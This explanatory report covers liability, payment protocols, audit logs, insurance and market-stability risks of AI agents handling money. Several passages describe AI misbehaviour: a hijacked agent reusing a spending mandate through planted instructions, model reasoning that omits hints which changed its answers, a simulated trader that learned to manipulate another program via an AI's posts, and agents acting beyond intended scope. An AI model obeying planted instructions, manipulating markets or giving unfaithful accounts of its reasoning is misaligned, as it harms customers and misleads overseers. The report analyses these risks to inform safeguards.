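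An agent that holds the key always passes this check. The bank may also rely on the account number even if it does not match the payee's name, unless the bank knows about the mismatch. So if the agent enters the builder's name with the other company's account number, the bank is usually not liable for paying the wrong company.

The company's remaining option is to claim under its contract with the agent's supplier. If the licence costs $30,000 a year and the contract caps claims at one year's fees, the company bears at least $20,000 of a $50,000 loss. To recover anything, it also has to show that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult if the supplier never promised that the agent would choose the right payee. Large companies can negotiate better terms, but a small business usually accepts the standard ones.

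British law lets banks contract out of many refund rules when dealing with larger businesses. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone acting for a customer is trying to defraud that customer. That duty grew out of cases about dishonest directors and employees, and it would not help a customer whose agent picks the wrong builder by mistake.

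### From a self-held wallet

Nobody has to refund a payment from a wallet whose owner holds the key. The owner can get the $50,000 back only if the recipient agrees to return it or a court can identify and reach the recipient. The owner could instead sue the agent's supplier, but an agent built from free, open-source code may not have one.

Sometimes the deployer is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that votes with digital tokens and runs its business through smart contracts. *CFTC v Ooki DAO* tested whether such a group can escape responsibility by having no company behind it. The founders of a crypto trading service had transferred control to a DAO in 2021 and told its members that this would protect the service from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal leveraged trading, and delivered the court papers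 through the service's online help box and discussion forum.

A federal judge in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment ordering it to pay a $643,542 penalty and shut down its website. A default judgment is weaker authority than a decision reached after full argument. The judge did not decide whether individual token holders had to pay.

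After a thief took about $55 million from the same trading service in 2021, some of the customers sued. In 2023 another federal court in California refused to dismiss their claim that the token holders were partners in a business. Partners can each be personally liable for what the partnership owes. If a DAO's agent mishandled a customer's $50,000, the customer might therefore be able to sue any large token holder whose name is known, even one who knew nothing about the payment.

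### Claims against the company that made the AI

A customer with no claim against a bank may sue the company that built the agent or the model. In most legal systems the customer has to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. That is difficult when even the developer can't explain why the model chose one builder over the other. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, unless the company had a special relationship with the customer.

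The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove.

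But the directive does not cover the $50,000. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. Under its recitals, "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. Treating data and money differently leads to odd results in crypto. An owner might have a claim for destroyed data if a faulty agent deleted the only copy of a wallet's key, but not if it sent the wallet's tokens to a stranger.

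The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, so it could have covered financial losses wherever national law did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. European customers who lose money through an agent therefore still depend on payment law, contracts and each country's negligence rules.

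### Whom a regulator can punish

Regulators can act against a firm without first settling who caused an error. They can punish a bank for weak controls even if the customer got the money back.

British regulators can also punish individuals. Each senior manager at a bank is responsible for specified parts of the business. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, the regulator can act against the manager if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. When the British bank TSB moved customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly. A manager who approves an outside company's AI agent could face similar questions about testing and monitoring.

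The FCA took the same position on agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page it published on 23 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must understand how much autonomy their agents have and be able to control them in real time. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

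That advice leaves banks to choose between refusing agents, which may fail customers who want agents to make payments for them, and accepting agents, which may mean having to refund the $50,000. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to try to secure good results for consumers, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether this might oblige a bank to accommodate such customers.

The FCA's powers over AI companies depend on what their products do. A company whose agent provides payment services or financial advice may need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. A company that only supplies the underlying model probably does not. Authorisation also affects compensation. British consumers can take a complaint about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the firm to pay. They generally can't use the service for a complaint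 about an unauthorised software supplier and would have to go to court.

The Bank of England has asked who should pay but has not answered. Its Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to trace an agent's authority. That would help to establish who authorised the $50,000 payment, but it would not determine who bears the loss if the agent had the authority to pay and the money went to the wrong payee.

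### Does existing law suffice?

The banking industry mostly wants to keep the existing rules. UK Finance's *Response to call for views* (2025) urged regulators to explore how current frameworks apply to agents instead of writing new ones. The *AI Adoption Plan* from GoCardless, a British payments company, reports that the Mills Review also did not call for a new regime, preferring to develop standards for trusted agents within existing plans for sharing financial data. UK Finance and GoCardless both have a commercial interest in avoiding new liabilities.

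Their best argument is about incentives. The customer chose the agent and can revoke its access, while the bank may never have heard of it. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from each customer. Refunding one $50,000 mistake would use up a year's income from 250 customers. A bank facing that risk would probably block outside agents, including the many that work well. Existing law has also worked for earlier technology. The tribunal in *Moffatt* needed no special rule for chatbots, and the court in *Quoine* applied ordinary contract law to trading software.

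Critics reply that the existing rules tend to put the loss on the party least able to prevent it. Suppose an agent service handles 50 million payments a year and sends one in 100,000 to the wrong payee, at an average of $2,000. Those 500 mistakes cost customers $1 million. A better check on payees would cost the service $300,000 a year and prevent 80% of the mistakes, or $800,000 of customers' losses. But if the contract caps each claim at $240, the service pays at most $120,000 without the check and $24,000 with it. The service would be spending $300,000 to save at most $96,000, and no single customer can buy the check instead.

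The example leaves out reputation, which a large supplier may want to protect by adding the check anyway. The bank might also be able to prevent the mistake more cheaply. British banks already compare the payee's name with the name on the account for many transfers, although an agent might ignore a warning that the names are only a close match.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers, according to what each supplier knew and could control. This would cover the agent's maker in the example. It would also require regulators to work out how much each company contributed to the loss, which could take years in a dispute over one payment. Large suppliers could afford such a dispute more easily than small ones.

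A narrower proposal would change only the definition of an authorised payment. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with the customer's permission for the agent to act within set limits. If the customer had limited the agent to $5,000 or to a list of approved payees, the $50,000 payment would be unauthorised and the bank would normally have to refund it. The bank would need to know the limits and would have a reason to enforce them. But if both companies were on the approved list, the payment would be within the limits and the customer would still lose the money.

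Lawmakers have not chosen between these approaches. The FCA and the Treasury are considering whether British payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. In the United States, Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

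The case for new rules is strongest for consumers who give their login to a third-party agent. A bank already has good reason to fix the agent in its own app, and a large company can negotiate with its suppliers. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent can't fix it or negotiate its terms, and under American law they may lose $49,950 more if they shared their login than if it was stolen.

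## Proving authority and setting money aside for losses

The customer whose agent sent $50,000 to the wrong company may be unable to prove what they authorised, and whoever is liable may be unable to pay. Signed mandates and detailed logs help show what the customer authorised. Escrow, collateral and insurance make it more likely that the loss will be covered, because someone commits the money before the agent acts.

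### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Under AP2, a customer signs two linked mandates. A checkout mandate specifies what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate specifies how much it may pay and to whom.

The sample files in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe an agent that buys a pair of limited-edition trainers for $199 while the customer is away. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

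1. The agent drafts both mandates. They allow one pair of these trainers, from one named shop, for up to $200.
2. The customer reads the limits on a screen that ordinary software controls, confirms with a fingerprint or similar, and the software signs. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of the sale, including the $199 price.
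4. The agent signs its approval of this particular sale with its own key. The approval includes a hash of the shop's description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the description.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures, the amount and the payee. It then releases a payment code for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the basket matches the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the code belongs to this sale.
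7. The processor takes the money, and it and the shop each return a signed receipt.

If a check fails, the receipt includes the error. A shop that is unsure whether a product fits the mandate can ask for the customer to come back and approve the sale in person.

The agent's key shows that the agent at the checkout is the one the customer authorised, but not who built or runs it. AP2 leaves that to other systems. One is Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which adds a signed identity to the agent's web requests, according to the payments company Eco. A bank may need both kinds of proof. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what it is allowed to do.

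Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for evidence of what a customer approved. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says card issuers, networks and shops can use it to check that approval without relying on any company's private logs.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature is strong evidence that the customer approved certain limits and that nobody has altered them since, but weaker evidence that the customer understood them. The agent drafts the mandate, so it can put the wrong company's name on the screen. If the customer signs without noticing, their signature is evidence against any claim they make later.

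AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement in which the agent's supplier, rather than the customer, signs with its own key after the customer approves. In a dispute, the customer would then face evidence produced by a company that might itself be liable.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop planted instructions. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. But a hijacked agent could try to use the same $200 mandate for two $199 purchases at once. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to do this, and payment companies may reject the second purchase but don't have to. Unless one of them keeps a count for each mandate, $398 could go through.

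An agent that stays within its limits can still choose badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and no human approved individual deals. Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had a weaker model. The stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one version, and the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12.

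Participants didn't notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had experienced both preferred the weaker model's results. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned. The volunteers were colleagues trading small items, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other markets. But every deal was authorised, so a signature proving that authority would not have helped anyone who regretted their deal.

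Sellers may also learn to exploit an agent's habits. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page influenced shopping agents even when they were instructed to ignore it. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), ratings, prices and persuasive messages swayed agents far more than they swayed the 30 people who took the same test. A seller who pays for the top position could win a sale that is within the mandate but bad for the customer.

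### A log that can explain a loss

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists the information a market needs once an agent can pay: who authorised the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct the events. Finding the cause of a loss requires more detail. The table shows one possible log for the $50,000 payment.

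| Record | What to store | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The signed limits, the signer and the expiry time | Whether the customer named the builder or only said "pay the builder" |
| Model | The exact version, its instructions and its list of tools | Whether an upgrade the night before changed how the agent matched names |
| Inputs | Full copies of everything the agent read, with sources and times | Whether a directory had mixed up the two companies |
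| Tool calls | Every instruction the agent sent, and the reply | The step at which the wrong account number first appeared |
| Checks and approvals | Each limit tested, each warning, and what the approver saw | Whether the bank warned that the name did not match |
| Outcome | Receipts, settlement and attempts to recover the money | Whether a faster response could have stopped the payment |

The log has to include full copies of the model's inputs, because a web page may change before anyone investigates. It also has to include the model's outputs, since the same model can respond differently to the same inputs.

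The agent must not be able to edit the log. Ordinary software should write it, under credentials the agent does not have. The software can also link the entries so that later changes show. If eᵢ is entry i and H is a hash function, the software stores with each entry

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Anyone who alters entry 3 changes h₃ and every later code. The owner of the log could still rewrite the entire chain, so a firm that wants others to trust its log should send the latest code to an outsider every day. Linking also cannot reveal actions that the software never recorded. The firm has to compare the log with the bank's list of payments to find those.

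Logs of this kind contain a lot of private information. AP2 limits who sees it by showing the checkout mandate to the shop and the payment mandate to the payment companies. A shared hash lets them match the two in a dispute. But AP2 does not specify how a dispute should run or how long anyone must keep the records. A customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so they may still need a log that a firm deleted after 90 days.

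### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

When an agent pays the wrong company, the reasons it wrote at the time or gives an investigator later may leave out what influenced the decision. Both are text generated by the same model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but an investigator has no easy way to tell which explanations are complete.

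An agent's stated reasons can still suggest causes to investigate. The developers of DX Terminal Pro discovered their agents' invented trading rules by reading what the agents wrote. An investigator can test whether a suspected cause mattered by rerunning the decision with one input changed. Suppose the agent picks the wrong company in 40 of 100 reruns with the original directory page, and in none of 100 after someone removes the other company's listing. That would show that the listing contributed, even if the agent gave a different reason. The investigator can run this test only if the log contains the full inputs and the provider still offers the model version that made the decision.

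### Named owners and overloaded approvers

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about agents that act beyond the scope and authority a user intended. Somebody at the firm has to know what that scope is. This can be a named owner, one person who sets the agent's mandate, receives its alerts, can stop it, and decides whether it restarts. The owner needs a deputy with the same powers in case a fault happens while the owner is on holiday.

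The owner should not control everything, however. Companies have long split payment duties among several people, so that whoever adds a supplier cannot also approve its invoices. Under the same separation of duties, an agent that proposes payments cannot edit the supplier list or its own limits, and a manager whose bonus depends on the agent's results should not raise those limits.

Human approval fails when one person has too much to approve. Suppose an employee has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes three minutes. Even without breaks, the employee has only 72 seconds for each payment. If two of the 400 are wrong, the employee soon learns that clicking "approve" is nearly always right.

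If a quick glance catches 10% of errors and a proper check catches 90%, the employee will catch 0.2 errors a day by glancing at everything. Suppose instead that software approves the routine payments and sends the employee only the 40 riskiest, which contain on average 1.5 of the day's two errors. The employee needs two hours to check them properly and catches 1.35 errors a day. The employee therefore catches nearly seven times as many errors by reviewing a tenth of the payments, provided the software is reasonably good at spotting risk.

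A firm can test whether its approvals still work by occasionally adding a payment request it knows is wrong, with a block that stops the money from leaving. Airports test their X-ray staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. An approver who catches only 4 of 20 planted errors provides little protection, and the firm should find this out before a dispute reaches court.

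### Who puts up the money

Even a perfect log is of little use to a customer if the liable company has no money. Other industries have dealt with this by requiring someone to commit funds in advance.

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | What it pays for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The customer, through a third party that holds the fee | A refund of the fee if the job fails | Does not cover the money the agent moves |
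| Collateral or a bond | The agent's supplier, or a guarantor | Losses up to the amount posted | Good suppliers may refuse to tie up cash |
| Reserve | The deployer or bank | Its own losses and refunds | Often too small for a very bad year |
| Insurance | An insurer, in return for a premium | Losses that the policy defines | Exclusions, and many claims at once |

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these in a proposed Agentic Risk Standard. The researchers come from organisations including Microsoft Research, Columbia University and Google DeepMind, and from two companies that build payment systems for agents and could profit if the standard catches on. Under the standard, escrow is enough for jobs such as writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee. Jobs where the agent must have the customer's money before anyone can judge the result also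 need collateral or insurance.

In their example, a customer called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He puts the agent's $2 fee in escrow and pays an insurer a $0.20 premium, and the agent's supplier posts $1 of collateral. The agent then receives the $10. If it completes the exchange, its supplier gets the fee and the collateral back. If it loses the whole $10, Andy gets his fee back, $1 from the collateral and $9 from the insurer, so he loses only the $0.20 premium. The insurer breaks even if the agent loses the full $10 in about 2.2% of such jobs ($0.20 ÷ $9).

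If the supplier refuses to post collateral, Andy can either cancel the job or go ahead without cover, in which case he must explicitly accept the whole risk.

Under the standard, an evaluator decides whether a job failed by comparing the result with the signed agreement. This is simple for a currency exchange, because a bank receipt shows what happened. It is also simple for the $50,000 payment if the agreement named the builder and the receipt names another company. It is much harder if a customer claims that the agent chose a poor investment, because the parties would have had to define "poor" in advance.

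Collateral may also improve the supplier's incentives. In the earlier example, a $240 cap on claims left an agent service with little reason to spend $300,000 on a better payee check. If the service had to forfeit the full $2,000 for every mistake, the check would save it $800,000 a year.

### Pricing the cover

Hua and colleagues start from the insurer's expected loss and add a margin. If p is the probability of failure, M the money at risk, D the collateral and λ the margin, the premium is

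p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Suppose the $50,000 payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going irrecoverably wrong and the supplier posts $5,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × $45,000 = $45, and a 10% margin makes the premium $49.50. If the true chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $225, and the insurer loses about $175 on an average payment. Insurers estimate the chance of a loss for cars and houses from decades of claims, but they have very little history for AI agents, and last year's figures may not apply to a new model. The researchers regard estimating risk as the main obstacle.

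The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs in which agents failed 15% of the time on average. With no margin and perfect knowledge of the risks, the insurer finished $1,412 in debt, while a 10% margin left it $3,419 ahead. They conclude that a margin is necessary, which is right in principle because an insurer without one has roughly even odds of losing money. However, the simulation used one fixed sequence of random numbers, so it is weak evidence that 10% is enough.

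Raising the margin from zero to 100% also cut the share of customers who bought cover from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in customers' losses fell from 61% to 24%.

The most worrying result came from an insurer that failed to recognise any risk. The formula set its premium at zero, so 82% of customers took the cover. They were very well protected, but the insurer lost $67,483. Customers can't easily distinguish a bargain from an insurer that is about to fail, so a regulator or auditor would need to check the insurer's risk estimates.

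### When many agents fail together

The simulation drew each failure independently, so one agent's mistake made another's no more likely. But agents that share a model can all fail for the same reason, and an insurer that ignores this will hold far too little money.

Suppose an insurer covers N = 10,000 agents. Each has a p = 1% chance a year of causing a loss of L = $10,000, so the insurer expects 100 claims worth $1 million. With a 10% margin, it charges $110 per agent and collects $1.1 million. The standard deviation of its yearly losses, a measure of how much they vary, is

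L × √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. If ρ is zero, the standard deviation is about $100,000, and a reserve of $1.4 million would run out less than once in 10,000 years. If ρ is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about $1 million. Such a small correlation would be hard to detect by comparing a few agents, yet it makes the losses ten times as variable.

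Averages can hide an even worse case. Suppose that once in 100 years a faulty model update makes half the agents fail, and that in other years only about 0.5% fail.

| | Failures | Insurer's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, average year | 100 | $1 million |
| Shared fault, 99 years in 100 | About 50 | $0.5 million |
| Shared fault, the remaining year | About 5,000 | $50 million |

The average loss is still about $1 million a year, so the premium looks right. In most years the insurer makes about $600,000, and there is an 82% chance that the fault will not occur in the first 20 years. If it doesn't, the insurer will have saved $12 million by then towards a $50 million bill. The insurer is in a similar position to the trading agent that sold crash insurance.

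Signing up more customers does not spread an insurer's risk if they all use the same model. The insurer can limit how many agents it covers on each model, but it must then know exactly which model every agent uses. It can also cap what it pays for any one event, but if 5,000 customers each claimed $10,000, a $10 million cap would leave them with $2,000 each.

Full collateral would pay everyone, because the money is already there when the agents fail. But suppliers would have to lock up $100 million for 10,000 agents. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, they would forgo $5 million annually, about five times the average losses the collateral covers.

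## How a few dominant systems can destabilise a market

An insurer that covers thousands of agents on one model can lose years of profit in a single event, and a market where those agents trade has a similar weakness. Three things can go wrong. A supplier that many firms share can fail and stop all their agents at once. One system can trade so much that its own orders move prices. Many small agents with different owners can make the same choice at the same time. A market may be safe from one of these risks and badly exposed to another, so a single measure of risk is not enough.

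### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Suppose four systems handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the trades in a market. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

The index runs from nearly zero, for a market of many tiny participants, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under the merger guidelines that American competition authorities issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized systems that would produce the same concentration, which is 3.3 here.

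The index depends on whether one measures shares by company or by model. If the two largest systems run on the same model, the shares by model are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the index is 5,400, which is equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized systems. The companies behind the two systems may still compete fiercely, and a regulator who looked only at company shares would calculate an index of 3,000.

### When a shared supplier fails

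Concentration among suppliers makes outages larger, but not necessarily more frequent. Suppose each model provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 1% of trading is then out of action however the market is divided. With p as the chance that a provider is down, the standard deviation of the share out of action is

√(p × (1 − p) × HHI ÷ 10,000)

This is 5.4 percentage points if the four systems use four separate providers, and 7.3 points if the two largest share a provider. Sharing also raises the worst single outage from 40% of trading to 70%.

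DIGIT reports that three providers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the October 2026 survey of British firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would be at least 79² ÷ 3, or about 2,080, even if the three had equal shares. The share was 73% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, although different firms answered the two surveys. Both figures count relationships, so a bank that runs everything on one cloud counts the same as one that uses it for a minor task.

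Model suppliers were less concentrated in 2024, when the three largest accounted for 44% of the suppliers that firms reported. Newer worldwide data suggest heavy reliance on a few companies. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the source of the CCAF figures cited earlier, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These percentages can't be used to calculate an HHI because many firms use several providers. A firm with two providers might be able to switch during an outage, or it might use each for a different job and have no backup for either.

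Firms also rely more on outside suppliers for the AI systems whose failure would do the most harm. In the British survey, these suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems but 53% of those that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网.

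A fault at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 illustrated how such a failure can spread across companies that share a supplier but have little else in common. The technology vendor Cognetryx reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase suspended trading, Robinhood customers could not place orders during market hours, and customers of Lloyds and Bank of Scotland could not get into their online accounts.

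A faulty model update may be worse than an outage because it is harder to notice, since the agents keep running but give wrong answers. If several banks use the same model to estimate how much they could lose on a bond, an update that makes the estimate too low would lead them all to buy too much of it. Comparing their estimates might not reveal the error, because all of them would be too low.

### When one system can move the price

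A large trader affects prices differently from a crowd of small ones. In a simple market model, each round changes the price by

δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ N

where N is the number of traders and δ describes how easily orders move the price. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell one share a round, δ is $10, and a single system controls 400 of the traders. If the system decides to sell, its orders push the price down by $4. If 400 separate owners each tossed a coin instead, their purchases and sales would mostly cancel out. The typical imbalance would be √400 = 20 shares, which moves the price by only 20 cents.

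A system with this much influence can profit by misleading others, as Eisenberg did at Mango Markets. An AI system may also find indirect ways to do this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The trader learned to manipulate another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its profit by about 50%.

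Size can also hurt the dominant trader. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives after one of its offices built positions so large that it could not sell them without moving the price against itself. Other traders noticed and bet against the bank. An AI agent with positions that large would have the same problem.

A model provider could influence prices without placing an order, and without intending or even noticing the effect. If 70% of trading agents use one model and an update makes its assessments of bank shares slightly more cautious, many of those agents may sell bank shares that week.

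There is little evidence that any AI agent could destabilise a major market today. The largest trading firms do not let AI decide trades on its own, and private investors' agents trade small sums. The risk is more realistic in thinly traded shares and tokens, where a few hundred thousand dollars can move the price.

### When many agents make the same choice

Correlated behaviour can occur without a dominant firm. According to The Next Web (2026), Breeden is concerned that agents could cause a market meltdown by acting identically, even if each acts rationally.

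If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, then averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0 the answer is n, and with r = 1 it is a single forecaster. Wang and Saxena mention a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which implies that r was about 0.68.

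That finding comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, people bet on the answer to a question, and the price of each answer shows how likely bettors collectively think it is. The researchers gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, $100 each to bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Each copy bet only when its confidence in an answer was higher than the market price.

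| Agents compared | Average correlation of errors | Ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Llama in the market | 0.70 | 1.38 independent forecasters |
| Copies of the same model, average of four model families | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.19 |

The market of ten agents picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did about equally well. Adding agents did not help because the formula's value approaches 1 ÷ r as n grows, so at a correlation of 0.70 even a million copies are equivalent to only about 1.43 independent forecasters.

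Part of the cause seems to be that companies train models to give answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. The training also made the models more accurate, so a deployer has good reason to choose the trained version even though it makes the market less diverse.

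These numbers should not be applied directly to trading. The models were mostly small, and none of the questions involved financial forecasting. The questions came from a test designed around popular misconceptions, which probably makes different models wrong in the same way.

In a second experiment, closer to trading, Ross, So and colleagues (2026, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*) asked seven models how much they would buy or sell in 64 invented market situations. The researchers removed the part of each trade that a gap between the asset's price and its true value could explain, then measured how closely the remainders agreed. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over an unlimited number of models would only reduce this to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging over two independent models.

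More capable models agreed more with each other. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, which suggests that counting suppliers is a poor way to measure this risk. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and many of the pairs share a model, so the result is tentative at best.

### One headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested whether agreement among agents could crash a market, which neither of the earlier experiments shows. They used the selling decisions they had measured in three small models.

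The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock, in steps of one second. The stock's underlying value stays at $100, but orders move its price, by up to five times as much when the market has been volatile. Value traders push the price back up by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below $100. Each AI agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, which is about how long the TradingAgents design takes to make one. Each agent sells as often as its model did in the earlier tests, and sells all its shares in one order.

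The researchers ran each setting 50 times with up to 800 agents and three kinds of shock. In the first, a fake headline reports an investigation into the company and reaches 14 in 15 agents. In the second, an investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% without agents. In the third, a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes causes a 9.2% crash similar to the one in 2010.

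When 100 agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 400 in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. The price fell by nearly 10% and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, because the agents had sold so many of their shares near the lowest price.

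The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, as many as the investor who sold over ten minutes and barely disturbed the market, but they move the price more because they sell faster. If sellers offload s shares a second, the price has to fall by s ÷ 80 dollars before the value traders will buy that many. The investor sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. The agents that saw the headline sell 112,000 shares in four minutes, or about 467 a second, so the price should fall by about $5.80. The simulated fall was larger, probably because orders arrived in bursts and the market became thinner as the price swung.

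Agents can also deepen a crash they did not start. DeepSeek tended to sell after steep falls if its position was already losing money, and 400 such agents deepened the 9.2% crash to 17.3%. The effect depended on how each model traded. Gemini's agents, which bought some of the dips, deepened the crash to 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because Luna never traded on price changes alone.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek.

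| Controls | Fake headline | Investor sells 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause for single shares | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never triggered in the 300 headline runs, because the agents' orders were spread over four minutes and the price band moved down with the price. In the simulated crash the size of 2010's, the pause triggered about twice per run but helped only partly.

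The fast halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a model. The hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position. Together they prevented the headline crash and reduced the larger crash to the size it would have been without agents. This protection also causes false alarms. In a calm hour, the fast halt stopped DeepSeek's agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini's 2.4 times.

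Faster models would not have helped, because when the agents decided every minute instead of every four, they sold into the fall sooner and the 2010-sized crash reached 35.9%.

### How far to trust the simulation

Several of the simulation's assumptions make a crash more likely. Every agent holds the same stock, and a position of 300 shares at $100 is worth $30,000, a lot for a private investor to give an experimental agent. If a typical position were worth $3,000, selling the same number of shares would take at least ten times as many agents. By default, Robinhood also asks customers to approve each trade, and those who are asleep or at work would not approve their sales within the same four minutes.

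When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a headline crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400, as did doubling the value traders' demand. Mixing the three models made little difference, because all three sold on the headline. Most of these changes raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but do not remove the danger.

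That number also grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to hold that one share and follow the same model's decisions.

Other simplifications could make the simulated crash too mild. The value traders always know what the share is worth and never run out of money, while real buyers may withdraw when prices fall, as many did in 2010. The simulated market also has only one share, so panic cannot spread to others.

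The agents mostly followed a table of earlier answers instead of consulting a model. To check the table, the researchers let Luna make live decisions for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the table.

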